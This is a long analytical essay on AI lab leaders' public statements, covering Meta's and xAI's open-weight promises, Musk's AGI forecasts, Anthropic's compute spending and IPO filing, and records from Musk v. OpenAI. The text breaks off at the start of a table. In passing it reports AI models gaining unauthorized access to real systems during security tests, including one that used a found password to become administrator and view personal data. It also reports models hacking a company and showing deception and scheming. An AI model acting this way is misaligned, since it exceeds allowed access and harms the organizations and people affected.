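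By then Spark was no longer Meta's best model. Three days earlier, in *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026), the company had announced two stronger models, which it kept proprietary. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, speaking for Meta, said the company generally doesn't release its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Meta kept its promise about Spark, but it did not release its best model.

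### A broken promise or an old exception?

Zuckerberg used an exception he had already stated, probably the commercial one. The Star's *Five takeaways from Zuckerberg’s 6,500-word manifesto on AI* (2026) reported that Meta had turned to models it could keep proprietary and charge for. He had described this case to Patel as one in which the model becomes the product. Safety may also have played a part, since Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before releasing it. But if Meta could make a version of Spark safe to release within about six months, the model's abilities alone probably did not keep it closed in April.

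In his 2025 letter, Zuckerberg gave safety as the reason to be careful about open releases and didn't mention money, so a historian who had only the letter would wrongly attribute the closed release of Muse Spark to caution. He was more candid in the 2024 podcast, because Patel kept asking whether Meta would really give away something that had cost $10 billion.

Zuckerberg worried that other labs would stop releasing their models if Meta did, but Chinese labs kept publishing theirs when Meta closed Muse Spark. In August 2026 he himself wrote in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* that the open-source ecosystem was strong. He may still prove right about American labs, which were the ones he had in mind when he talked about Android.

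The essay repeats much of the case he made in 2024, including the argument that everyone is safer if defenders have strong AI. His new evidence was that Hugging Face, the company OpenAI's models had hacked that July, had used open models to repair its systems. That shows that open models help defenders, but not that they help defenders more than attackers. On biological weapons, he wrote that Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful examples began to appear. Meta could change or switch off a model that it runs on its own computers, but with open weights it could only adjust the next model.

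Zuckerberg also wrote that the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep "them for themselves". Kitson contrasts similar remarks on the Sources podcast with Meta's closed approach to its best model. The two are partly compatible, because a company can let people use a model without letting them download it. But users of a closed model depend on its owner's permission, which is what Zuckerberg had disliked about Apple.

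Meta now has the written criteria Patel asked for in 2024. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model met the release thresholds of the company's safety framework. Zuckerberg also promised that Meta's independent directors would approve the criteria and review each release against them. This limits his discretion, but only weakly, because he controls a majority of the shareholder votes that elect the directors.

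### Musk's warnings before and after xAI

Musk warned about AI long before he had an AI lab. In October 2014 he told an audience at MIT that developing AI was "summoning the demon" and that there should probably be some regulatory oversight. He helped found OpenAI the next year and left its board in 2018. That September he told Joe Rogan on The Joe Rogan Experience that he had tried for years to persuade people to slow down and regulate AI, that this had been futile, and that he had become more fatalistic.

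In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking labs to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The same month, he incorporated xAI. When he presented the company that July, he said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic. In June 2025 he told young founders that AI would come whether or not he took part, and that he would rather participate than watch.

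Musk's estimate of the danger hardly changed as he joined the race to build AI. In March 2024 he put the chance that AI would end humanity at about 10% or 20%. In February 2025 he told Rogan that there was an 80% chance of a good outcome and "only a 20% chance of annihilation". The second estimate equals the top of his earlier range, though the word "only" makes it sound more cheerful. He gave no period for either figure, so we can't tell from them whether he thought the danger was getting closer.

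The February 2026 interview with Musk spent 23 minutes of nearly three hours on alignment, according to the chapter list from Cheeky Pint, the show of Patel's co-host John Collison. Musk doubted that people could stay in charge of AIs vastly more intelligent than they were, and thought the best they could do was give those AIs good values. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* also covers the public argument at the time about safety at xAI, "or the lack thereof".

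### Truth-seeking as a safety plan

The value Musk most wants to give AI is a desire for truth. He explained the idea to Tucker Carlson in April 2023, before he had announced xAI, and has repeated it since. It has three steps:

1. An AI that tries as hard as it can to find the truth will want to understand the universe.
2. Humans are one of the more interesting things in the universe.
3. An AI that wants to understand the universe will therefore keep humans around.

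Part of this is sensible. An honest AI is easier to supervise because people can ask what it is doing and trust the answer. Musk likes to cite the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL kills the crew after its makers order it to conceal the purpose of the mission, as a warning against forcing an AI to lie.

The last step is weak because curiosity alone would give an AI no reason to care whether people were happy or free. Biologists find mice interesting and keep millions of them in cages. An AI could also satisfy its curiosity with only a few people, or with records of them. The first step is doubtful too, since a system can report facts accurately without wanting to discover more. Legg's plan for an ethical AI had a similar gap, because he too could describe the character he wanted better than how to produce it.

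The first step has proved hard in practice for Grok, xAI's chatbot. In July 2025, after xAI changed its instructions, Grok praised Hitler in public posts, and the company apologized. Days later, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. Consulting Musk's opinions is a poor way to look for the truth, though a system trained to please its owner could easily do it.

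### Musk's dates

Musk is more willing than most lab leaders to give dates in his forecasts. He has used two fairly stable thresholds, an AI smarter than any single human and an AI smarter than all humans combined. He gave several of these forecasts in posts on X, which are usually clearer about the threshold than his interviews.

| Date of forecast | Smarter than any single human | Smarter than all humans combined |
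|---|---|---|
| July 2020, The New York Times | Before July 2025 ("vastly smarter than humans") | |
| July 2023, live audio on Twitter | Mid-2028 to mid-2029 | |
| March 2024, X | 2025 | 2029 |
| December 2024, X | End of 2025 | Perhaps 2027 or 2028 |
| January 2026, Davos | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | 2030 or 2031 |

By his own account, Musk's forecast for 2025 failed, because three weeks after the deadline he still placed the event in the future. His predicted date moved one year later in the 13 months between December 2024 and January 2026. That drift of about 0.9 years per year is close to always saying "next year". His forecast about all humans combined drifted by about 0.8 years per year from March 2024 to January 2026.

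The drift reverses when measured from July 2023, when Musk put the first threshold around the start of 2029. By January 2026 he had moved that date about two years earlier, a drift of roughly −0.8. He brought his dates forward sharply in xAI's first year and has been pushing them back since.

Musk's forecast for 2026 will be harder to dismiss than his 2025 one, because AI has since helped to solve famous open problems in mathematics. He never specified what the AI had to be smarter at, so he can claim success in mathematics, while critics can point to everyday tasks that models still fail.

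### Grok's weights

Musk told Fridman in November 2023 that he leaned toward open-sourcing AI. He announced the first release of Grok's weights the following March, eleven days after suing OpenAI. In February 2025 he said that, as a general rule, xAI would open-source each version of Grok once the next one was "fully out".

| Model | Launch | What Musk promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
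| Grok-1 | November 2023 | March 11, 2024: weights that week | Released on March 17, 2024 |
| Grok 2 | August 2024 | February 2025: weights when Grok 3 was "mature and stable", probably within a few months | Released on August 23, 2025 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | August 2025: weights in about six months | Still closed when Grok 4 came out in July 2025 |

xAI kept the first promise to the day. It kept the second late, or just about on time if "a few months" can mean six. By then Grok 4 had been out for six weeks, so the released model was two generations old. Its license also forbade people to use it for training other AI models, whereas Grok-1 had come with a standard license that allowed almost anything.

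Under Musk's earlier rule, xAI should have released Grok 3's weights once Grok 4 was fully out, but he instead promised to release them in about February 2026. Whether he kept that promise depends on the day xAI uploaded the weights, because his announcements give only his intention.

Meta and xAI started from different positions but now have similar policies. Each keeps its strongest model closed and releases the weights of a weaker or older one. The gap is smaller at Meta, which released Muse Spark Open three days after it announced Muse Wonder. But Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, so running it at home takes two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers.

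### How to read a conditional promise

Historians can use a leader's stated conditions to identify which changes to expect. A reader of Zuckerberg's three conditions in April 2024 would not have known when Meta would close a model, but would have known to watch whether it began to charge for access. He added another condition in 2025, saying that Meta would rethink the Llama license if it drove developers away. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard license with few restrictions, though it kept some commercial limits on Muse Spark Open.

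Conditions also make it harder to show that a promise was broken. Only Meta can judge whether a release is "helping us", and only xAI can judge whether Grok 3 is "mature and stable". Musk's promise was testable because he added a rough date, but Zuckerberg's had no date or measure, so almost anything Meta did would have been consistent with it. A historian should record who decides whether a condition has been met, and whether the speaker cites that condition when the policy changes.

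Headline writers tend to drop the conditions speakers attach to their predictions. Patel's second interview with Zuckerberg is now titled "AI will write most Meta code in 18 months", but Zuckerberg said he "would guess" that AI would write most of the code for Meta's own AI research within 12 to 18 months. The title omits both the hedge and the limit to AI research, so someone scoring it in October 2026 would have counted code from the whole company.

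### Do their positions follow their interests?

Meta has tended to favor open weights more when it was behind. It gave Llama away while OpenAI led, kept Muse Spark closed when it hoped to catch up, and returned to open weights as Chinese models gained users. In Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*, an analyst and self-described cynic suggested that Zuckerberg wrote his August essay to be in the conversation with people like Amodei. The essay came less than three weeks after the start of a paid advertising campaign for Meta's view of AI, described in Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026).

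Some of Zuckerberg's critics reject his motives but accept part of his argument. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future told the Associated Press that Zuckerberg was right that open-source AI is important, but that only Meta would benefit if everyone used its systems. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026) also quotes Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who doubts that Meta could control something much smarter than people. Aguirre pointed out that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies.

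The best defense of Zuckerberg is that he never hid the commercial motive. He told Patel that Meta would release models as long as doing so helped the company, and he acted accordingly. His argument for spreading power also changed little between 2024 and 2026, although Meta closed its best model in that time. Meta would have to release a model that would clearly earn more if kept closed to show that he holds this view for more than commercial reasons.

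Musk asked for a pause when OpenAI was ahead and he had no model of his own. Once he had one, he argued for taking part in AI development. In the February 2026 interview he also predicted that within about three years the cheapest place to run AI would be in orbit. SpaceX, which sells the rockets that would carry the computers there, had bought xAI three days earlier.

But nearly five years before he announced xAI, Musk told Rogan that slowing AI down was futile, so he didn't invent that argument to excuse the company. In August 2024, when xAI was already competing at the frontier, he supported a California bill that would have made large AI developers test their models for catastrophic risks. OpenAI and Zuckerberg's Meta opposed it. The bill would have bound xAI too, so his support is better evidence of real concern than any percentage he gave on a podcast.

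## How far investors, recruits and regulators shape the statements

Zuckerberg's and Musk's views on open weights tended to follow their companies' interests. Such interests can also shape a lab leader's forecasts, but the direction of the bias is harder to predict because a leader on a podcast is talking to several audiences that want different things.

| Audience | What it wants to hear | Likely effect on the speaker |
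|---|---|---|
| Investors | A huge market will open soon, and the company will survive until then | Earlier dates, milder dangers |
| Recruits | The work is urgent and important | Earlier dates, serious dangers |
| Regulators | The company is frank and will accept rules | Serious dangers |
| Customers | The product works now and will stay on sale | Fewer dates, milder dangers |
| Rivals | Anything about plans, costs or methods | Vagueness about the company's own figures |
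| The public | Jobs and families are safe | Later dates, milder dangers |

Predicting an early date for AGI can help a company raise money, but it gives governments a reason to intervene and opponents a statement to cite in court. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported that the nonprofits suing the companies cited their leaders' own warnings. A leader may also choose a date to appeal to one powerful listener. Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* cites a New York Times report that shortly before the January 2025 inauguration, Altman told Donald Trump that the industry would deliver AGI during Trump's term.

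Investors don't insist that lab leaders predict early dates. Sutskever told Patel that a human-like learner was 5 to 20 years away, and his company has raised billions of dollars since.

### Four explanations for an early date

Critics usually ask whether the leaders are promoting their companies or saying what they believe, but there are at least two other possibilities. People who expect AGI soon may be the ones who seek these jobs, and a leader may stress the urgency in order to make governments act.

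| Explanation | When forecasts should change | What the speaker should say in private | How the speaker should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Before the company raises money | Later dates | As if AGI were further off |
| Sincere belief | After technical news | The same dates | As if the date were probably right |
| Selection of believers | Hardly at all on taking the job | The same dates | As if the date were probably right |
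| Strategic warning | When governments are making decisions | Less alarming things | By supporting rules that bind the company |

The leaders may sincerely believe what they say about AGI and still be a selected group, since someone who expected AGI in 2080 would have been unlikely to start a company to build it. If so, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

There is some direct evidence that lab leaders use warnings strategically. Hassabis has admitted to using a more urgent tone so that governments would pay attention. Patel put Amodei's words "That's why I'm sending this message of urgency" at the top of the page for their February 2026 interview. Hassabis and Amodei could believe the dates they predict and still choose their tone for effect.

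### Old forecasts and funding rounds

Forecasts that leaders made before they had investors are the easiest to interpret. Legg published his predicted dates before DeepMind existed, and Altman warned about superhuman AI before he helped found OpenAI. Investors can't have created these beliefs, which fits the idea that people who already held them sought the jobs. But an early forecast doesn't show why a leader still repeats it.

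In early 2025 Axios argued that "a few years" was a convenient timeline because it is close enough to be tantalizing, but far enough away that most people will have forgotten the promise by the time a leader makes it again. The article also complained that the industry kept promising breakthroughs around a corner "it never seems to turn", and pointed out that models still failed to count the letters in long words. That complaint is much less convincing now, because models have since proved famous theorems and, by Todd's scoring, the company leaders had been only a little too optimistic.

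The argument about convenient timelines is easier to test, because it predicts a drift of about one, meaning that the forecast date moves back about a year for every year that passes. Musk's forecasts since late 2024 come close to that. Legg has kept his date, Hassabis's barely moved between January 2025 and October 2026, and Amodei's drift depends on which statements a historian compares. Axios's description therefore fits Musk better than it fits Hassabis, Amodei and Altman, the three men Axios quoted.

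All three became more confident during the winter of 2024–25. Hassabis shortened his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to three to five, Amodei said he was more confident than ever, and Altman wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Technical news explains this better than promotion does. OpenAI had just shown that reinforcement learning could teach models to reason, and in December its o3 model solved about 25% of a set of very hard mathematics problems that earlier models could hardly solve. Hassabis also had less reason to promote his work, since Google pays for his research and he had no funding round to prepare for. The three men follow one another's statements, so they may also have reacted partly to each other.

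Amodei's forecasts do not appear to have followed Anthropic's fundraising. The company raised $30 billion in February 2026. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that it closed a $65 billion round on May 28, at a valuation of $965 billion. The company sold shares to the public in November. In February Amodei sounded less confident than he had in March 2025, and in June, just after the second round, his date was almost the same. If he were adjusting his dates to attract investors, he should have moved them earlier ahead of each sale.

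That is only slight evidence against promotion, because anything Amodei said in 2026 came within about three months of one of these sales. The comparison would work better for a company that rarely raises money.

### Why Anthropic did not buy more computing power

Spending looks like a better test, since a company that expects a country of geniuses soon should want as many computers as possible to run it on. Patel raised this with Amodei in February 2026. Amodei had recently told another interviewer that Anthropic bought computing power more responsibly than its competitors, and Patel thought such caution suited someone with longer timelines.

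Amodei replied that he was confident about the technology but less sure how quickly it would bring in money. Trillions of dollars in revenue might follow a year or two after the country of geniuses, or conceivably five, but companies have to reserve data centers a year or two ahead. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to an annual rate of roughly $10 billion at the start of 2026. If that continued, the rate would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion a year later. Anthropic could order computing power on that basis, at $1 trillion a year or $5 trillion over five years. But Amodei said such an order would bankrupt the company if growth came a year late, if it were fivefold instead of tenfold, or even if revenue reached $800 billion instead of $1 trillion.

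A simple calculation shows which of these cases would be fatal. If revenue starts the year at an annual rate *R* and grows smoothly by a factor *g*, the company takes in

revenue for the year = *R*(*g* − 1) / ln *g*.

| Case | Annual rate at end of 2027 | Revenue in 2028 | Shortfall on a $1 trillion bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold growth on schedule | $1 trillion | $3.9 trillion | None |
| $800 billion, then no growth | $800 billion | $800 billion | $200 billion |
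| Fivefold growth | $250 billion | $621 billion | $379 billion |
| Tenfold growth, a year late | $100 billion | $391 billion | $609 billion |

The year's delay would be ruinous, because the shortfall would be more than seven times the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised in November 2026, a record according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The $800 billion example is weaker, because if revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would pass $1 trillion about five weeks later. The company would be in serious trouble only if growth had also nearly stopped.

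Patel objected that if existing companies were slow to hire the geniuses, the geniuses could start their own companies or work on better AI. Amodei asked whether spending $1 trillion a year would achieve much more than spending $300 billion. Patel said it would if a competitor was spending $1 trillion, and Amodei replied that the competitor might go bankrupt first.

Amodei also argued that the industry as a whole was already building what Patel expected. He estimated that it was adding 10–15 gigawatts of computing power in 2026, that this would roughly triple each year, and that a gigawatt cost $10–15 billion a year. His figures of about 100 gigawatts in 2028 and 300 in 2029 imply annual costs of $1–1.5 trillion for 2028 and $3–4.5 trillion for 2029, so his "multiple trillions" fits 2029 but hardly 2028.

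### Does the answer save the belief or hide it?

Amodei's answer does reconcile his forecast with his caution. Suppose a huge order gains the company *G* if revenue arrives on time and costs it *L* if it doesn't, and *p* is the chance that it does. The order makes sense only if

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

If bankruptcy would be nine times as bad as the extra profit would be good, the order is worth placing only when the chance of earning that profit exceeds 90%. Amodei gave only about even odds that the technology would arrive within one to three years, and he thought the revenue might come later still, so someone with his stated beliefs should refuse the order.

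But someone who privately thinks the chance is 5% should also refuse. The refusal shows only that Amodei was less than 90% sure of the revenue, so a historian can't use it to determine whether he believed his own date. Patel made nearly the same point when he told Amodei that his outlook seemed compatible with being ten years away from trillions of dollars of value. "That's just not my view," Amodei said, and predicted trillions in revenue before 2030. This prediction is a better test than the orders because it has a deadline, although a company could earn trillions from AI that falls short of a country of geniuses.

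Anthropic has since published figures for its spending. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported commitments of at least $475 billion to cloud providers, and up to $750 billion with leased chips. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, put the total at up to $567 billion, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put it at roughly $800 billion. The totals probably differ because the reports count leases differently. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, found $321.4 billion of signed leases that had not yet started. Adding these to Kahn's cloud figure gives $796 billion, close to Mowshowitz's total.

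Anthropic will pay these totals over many years, so they are less of a bet on powerful AI than they sound. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the longer-term bill at about $45.8 billion for the year to September 2027, excluding purchases from SpaceX that either side can end at 90 days' notice. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $67 billion. A company with that income could commit to next year's bill without expecting powerful AI.

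So far, Amodei's caution looks sensible. Revenue at first grew much faster than he had assumed, reaching an annual rate of $47 billion by late May, about twice what tenfold growth would have produced. Anthropic admitted in its filing that it had underestimated its need for computing power (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Growth then slowed to 45% in the third quarter, or about 4.4-fold a year, which is below the fivefold rate at which, by his account, a trillion-dollar order would have bankrupted the company.

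The split in Anthropic's computing budget may reveal more than the total. In the first half of 2026 it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development and $2.4 billion on serving customers, so about 80% went on future models. In his interview with Patel, Amodei had used an even split to illustrate a profitable lab. Anthropic could have reported higher profits by spending less on research, which suggests that its leaders do expect better models to be worth a great deal. But a company with modest expectations would also have to keep improving its models to retain its customers.

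### What the law does to a leader's words

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), published on October 26, 2026, includes the prospectus for its share sale. Under US law, people who buy the shares can sue if such a document misstates an important fact or omits one they needed, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Investors can also sue over a misleading podcast remark, but they normally have to prove that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

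A forecast is an opinion, and the law treats opinions differently from facts. In a 2015 case involving Omnicare, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement doesn't become a false statement of fact just because it turns out wrong. The company can still be liable if it didn't hold the opinion, or if the opinion was misleading because the company left out facts about its basis. A court may therefore have to decide whether the speaker believed the forecast, as a historian would.

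Before the filing came out, The State of AI argued that Anthropic had faced no penalty for its candor but soon would. If the company described the dangers as its own staff do, opposing lawyers and short sellers could quote the admission. Playing the dangers down would also have drawbacks.

The law limits publicity as well. A company generally can't offer its shares to the public until it has publicly filed, and regulators may treat publicity that stirs up interest in the shares as an offer. When Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted a confidential draft filing, it gave no price or number of shares and stated that the notice was not an offer. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a company must also publish its filing at least 15 days before its road show, the meetings at which executives present the shares to investors. A badly timed interview can cause problems,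 as in 2004, when Playboy published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company went public and Google added the text to its prospectus.

If Amodei said less about revenue or dates between June and November 2026 than he had in February, he may have been following legal advice, so a historian shouldn't assume he had changed his mind. The rules did not stop him from talking about danger. In September he warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

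### The filing beside the interviews

Anthropic's filing and Amodei's public statements describe much the same dangers.

| Subject | Anthropic's filing, October 2026 | Amodei in public |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | A 10–25% chance |
| AI acting alone | Could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" | Agents that could take over the internet, perhaps by September 2027 |
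| Safety falling behind | Capabilities may advance faster than safety measures | "we need to slow down" |
| Models hiding their aims | The ability to measure alignment "may decline" | Models have shown deception and scheming |
| Revenue | Growth rate expected to decline | Growth likely to slow somewhat in 2026 |

The 10–25% figure comes from *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The passages about catastrophe that Nolan, Mills and Ortutay quote from the filing give no probability or date. They are good evidence that Anthropic's leaders consider the dangers real enough to disclose, but they can't confirm Amodei's odds or timeline.

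Specific admissions in a company's risk warnings are more useful than the length of those warnings. Anthropic's risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public, but companies list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during security tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, then changed settings and viewed someone's personal information.

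Readers disagreed about how frank the filing was. Mills called it unusually candid. Mowshowitz thought it played down the danger "quite a lot", mentioning existential risk only briefly so that Anthropic would sound like a normal company. Mills was comparing Anthropic with other companies that had gone public, while Mowshowitz was judging it as a company that claims a grand mission. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that Anthropic had written little about the risks to everyone else. That is a fair complaint about the rules for a prospectus, which exists to inform investors, but a weaker one about Anthropic's honesty.

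In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic also told investors that its core business plan is to have AI improve itself, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed. This is more direct evidence of what its leaders believe, and it is hard to explain as pure promotion. If they privately thought that self-improving AI was a long way off, they were taking a legal risk by telling investors it was central to their plans.

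Amodei was more guarded in an interview that September, when Anderson Cooper asked whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) reports that Amodei turned to Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned, and insisted that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic. Coxon rejected that account almost immediately. Amodei had a percentage he could have given, but he may have avoided giving it because of the coming share sale, or because a blunt yes would have become the headline.

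### The November statement and the replies

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, its critics published the MisAnthropic Statement. They wrote that the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, said in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had "joined" the coalition behind the statement. Six days later, its newsletter reported that the center had led the effort and that more than 1,000 people had signed (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #86*, 2026).

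The signers had different reasons for objecting. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists Nobel and Turing Award winners alongside Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Beff Jezos, who belongs to a movement that wants AI to advance faster. Someone who thinks AI is deadly and someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated can both find Anthropic inconsistent. The number of signatures is therefore evidence of how widely people distrusted the company, but it doesn't establish whether they thought Amodei was insincere, or sincere but reckless.

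A leader can race to build something he sincerely believes is dangerous. Amodei's defense is that others will build it anyway and that Anthropic will do it more safely. So8res was unsure whether that could justify building superintelligence, but argued that anyone who builds it must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. This suggests that whether a leader pushes for rules that would slow every lab, including his own, is a better test of his sincerity than whether his lab races. Amodei did ask in June for the government to have the power to block unsafe models.

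Critics can answer that Anthropic kept its own promises only while doing so cost it little money. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that the company was worth around $4 billion in September 2023, when it promised to pause if its models outran its safety measures. Anthropic replaced that promise in February 2026 with published safety goals on which it grades itself. By then investors valued it at $380 billion, so a pause would have put far more money at risk. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that the company no longer thought unilateral commitments made sense.

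In the same month, though, Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to Nolan, Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated it a national security risk. Anthropic won most of its case in a district court in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. The refusal is strong evidence that Anthropic's leaders will give up money for some of their stated values, but it has little bearing on whether they believe the dates they give for the arrival of powerful AI.

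On November 30, eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei took another costly step by pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the filing that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. A wish to promote the company doesn't explain the pause, since many of Anthropic's customers can cut their spending or leave with little notice.

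The evidence is somewhat weaker because Anthropic had already raised its money. A pause in general release is also narrower than a pause in training. The company will lose little by waiting a few weeks between models. But if it holds a model back while customers move to a rival's better one, the pause will be much stronger evidence of sincerity than anything Amodei has said in an interview.

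## Checking interviews against emails, depositions and court filings

Most of the private records that can test these interviews come from one lawsuit, Musk v. OpenAI. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million while it was a young nonprofit. In 2024 he sued the company, along with Altman and Brockman, accusing them of secretly building a moneymaking business. People had to hand over emails and answer questions under oath. Historians often wait decades for material like this, but they can read it now, while the people involved are still giving interviews.

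### What the lawsuit made public

| Record | What it covers | Who chose the public part |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' emails, 2015–2018 | Plans, pay, fear of DeepMind, control of the company | Both sides in court; OpenAI in blog posts |
| Brockman's journal | Private thoughts about Musk and about making OpenAI a business | Musk's lawyers, the judge, then OpenAI in reply |
| Sutskever's deposition, October 2025 | Altman's firing and return | Lawyers, who filed excerpts |
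| Trial testimony, spring 2026 | The founding, the firing, the honesty of Musk and Altman | Lawyers, through their questions |

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* is a reader's compilation of emails from the court files and from two sets that OpenAI published in 2024. Some names and passages remain redacted.

In a deposition, lawyers question a witness under oath before a trial, and a court reporter records the exchange word for word. *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a copy posted on a forum, contains 27 pages of a record that runs to at least 353. Some of its lines are plainly out of order, and one page ends with Musk's lawyer asking why the board gave in and brought Altman back, but the next page doesn't include an answer. Anyone quoting an exchange should check the court's own file.

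In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted parts of Brockman's journal, which was still under seal, when she refused OpenAI's request to end the case without a trial. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a site that follows AI lawsuits, reported that she thought the entries could be read to support Musk's claim of fraud. Her view is weaker evidence of fraud than it sounds, because at that stage a judge has to read the evidence in favor of the side that wants a trial.

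The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On May 18, 2026, nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explains that the jury was only advising the judge, but she adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. According to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, she said a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding.

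Musk had three years to sue, and the jurors found he had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). They did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The verdict is therefore evidence about what Musk knew and when, but not about whether Altman or Brockman broke a promise.

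### Oaths, cross-examination and the choice of exhibits

An oath makes witnesses careful about facts, often by making them say less. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked who was paying Sutskever's legal fees, Sutskever said he had a guess but wasn't sure. When pressed, he said it was probably OpenAI, because he didn't know who else it would be. He also confirmed that he still had a financial stake in OpenAI and that it had grown in value since he left. The stake makes his testimony against Altman more credible, since he could lose money by damaging the company. But he also runs a competitor, which gives him a reason to damage it.

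Cross-examination shows where a claim came from. Molo had Sutskever confirm the harshest line of a memo Sutskever had written about Altman. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, then went through the memo asking for the source of each accusation. The answer was nearly always Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time. Sutskever said he had not checked with the other people named because it "didn't occur" to him. A podcast host would probably not have gone through the document page by page.

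Lawyers can also suggest answers. When Eddy asked how Sutskever had obtained some texts between Altman and Brockman, he didn't remember. She asked whether they came from Murati, and he replied, "Oh, I think they came from Mira Murati, yes." The question may have reminded him, or he may have accepted a likely suggestion. A lawyer's question is not evidence and can contain errors. Eddy once said that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, was married to Dario Amodei, who is her brother. Sutskever corrected her, but someone searching the transcript for the two names could copy the mistake.

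Each side also chose the documents that helped its case, and the stakes were high. Musk wanted tens of billions of dollars, the reversal of OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, and the removal of Altman and Brockman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. His lawyers gave Sutskever exhibits they had already highlighted, while OpenAI's lawyers received unmarked copies.

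In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI accused Musk of cherry-picking from Brockman's journal and notes of what Musk had said in 2017. Musk's side had written in a court filing that he wanted OpenAI to remain "essentially philanthropic". OpenAI published a longer extract, in which he also talked about moving from a nonprofit to a "B-corp" or "C-corp", two kinds of company.

*Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* (Yuan, 2026) reports that Musk's lawyer stressed journal entries at the trial in which Brockman had reservations about the conversion. Brockman testified that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. The entries don't refute his testimony, because he could have had doubts about the conversion without having promised not to make it. A private journal is much better evidence of what its writer was thinking that day than of what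 he had agreed with someone else.

News reports of testimony can introduce errors. Bloomberg Government reported that Murati recalled Musk "creating chaos" among OpenAI's top executives. But she joined the company in 2018, after Musk had left its board, and Sutskever used the same phrase about Altman in his memo, so the reporter may have written the wrong name. The recording of her testimony would show which name she said.

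### The firing of Sam Altman

Checking an interview against a record can have one of four results. The record may confirm what the speaker said, contradict it, or show that it was true but incomplete because it left out something that changes its meaning. If the available records can't settle whether a claim is true, it is undecidable.

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within a week. Four months later, he and Fridman talked about the crisis for about 23 minutes, and neither mentioned the board's accusation.

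| What Altman told Fridman | What the record adds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
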